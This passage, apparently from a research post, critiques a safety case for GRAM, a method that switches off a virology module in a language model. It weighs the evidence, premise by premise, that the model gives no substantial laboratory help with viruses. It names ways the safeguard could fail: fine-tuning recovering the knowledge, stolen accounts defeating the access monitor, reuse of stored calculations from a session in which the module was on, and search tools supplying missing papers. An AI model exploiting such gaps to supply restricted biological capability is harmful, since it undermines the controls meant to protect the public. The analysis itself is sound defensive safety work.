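| The core doesn't hold it | prediction gets worse without the module, and brief fine-tuning recovers little | partly supported |
| Other modules don't restore it together | tests with one other module on at a time | untested for combinations |
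| The switch works | the switch multiplies the module's output by zero | partly supported |
| Tools or retrieval don't supply it | none | untested |

The developer wants to know whether the model would help someone in a laboratory, but all the evidence in the first three rows relies on Roland and colleagues' measurements of how well it predicts text. A safety case would have to state the assumption that text prediction is a good guide to laboratory help, and support it, for example by asking the model to troubleshoot experiments with the module on and then off. That test would need a fairly capable model, because one with 800 million parameters might fail with or without the module.

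The evidence only partly supports the second premise because the core learned from half of the virology batches, the fine-tuning test used a weak attack, and nobody has tested GRAM after post-training.

"Substantial" needs a definition too. A developer could compare the model with one that had never trained on virology papers, which would show whether the removal worked. But both models might still be helpful, so to support the original claim, the developer should also compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine.

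The 800M model has three modules besides virology, which can be on or off in eight combinations. The main results test the third premise on the four combinations with at most one of these modules on. The three pairs and the full set of three are untested, because the test with all four modules on included virology. In this model the gap is probably harmless, because cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp have little to do with viruses. It would matter much more in a model with separate modules for genetics, immunology and vaccine production, where two modules might supply most of the knowledge in the missing one. The developer could run the four missing tests without training anything new.

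*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) divides access control for language models into a monitor that gathers information about a request, an allocator that decides how much the model may use, and an enforcer that applies the decision inside the model. Its enforcer works differently from GRAM's, so its results aren't evidence about GRAM, but the division is useful here because the switch involves more than arithmetic.

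GRAM's enforcer is simple enough to trust if the software implements it correctly. The developer would still need evidence that the monitor can recognise a stolen account and that the allocator never gives an ordinary user the settings meant for a virology laboratory. The developer should also check that the server doesn't reuse calculations stored during a session in which the module was on. GRAM isn't in production use, so there is no evidence yet on any of these points.

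The last premise is probably the weakest. A model without its virology module can still read, summarise and reason about biology, and a search tool can supply papers it was not trained on. The model and the search tool could each pass a separate check and still give substantial help together, as in Spera's example. The developer would have to test the model with the tools that customers will connect to it, or restrict what those tools can find.

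Because two premises are untested, the argument doesn't establish that the model gives no substantial help, but the evidence supports a more modest claim about the component. With the virology module off and at most one other module on, the 800M model predicts virology text about as poorly as a model that never trained on virology papers, judging by average results for the removed subjects. This claim holds only before post-training, and only if nobody fine-tunes the model on much more than half a million tokens of virology or gives it the missing papers. A developer could state these conditions in a component safety case, so that a company that connected the model to a library of scientific papers would know the claim no longer covered its product.
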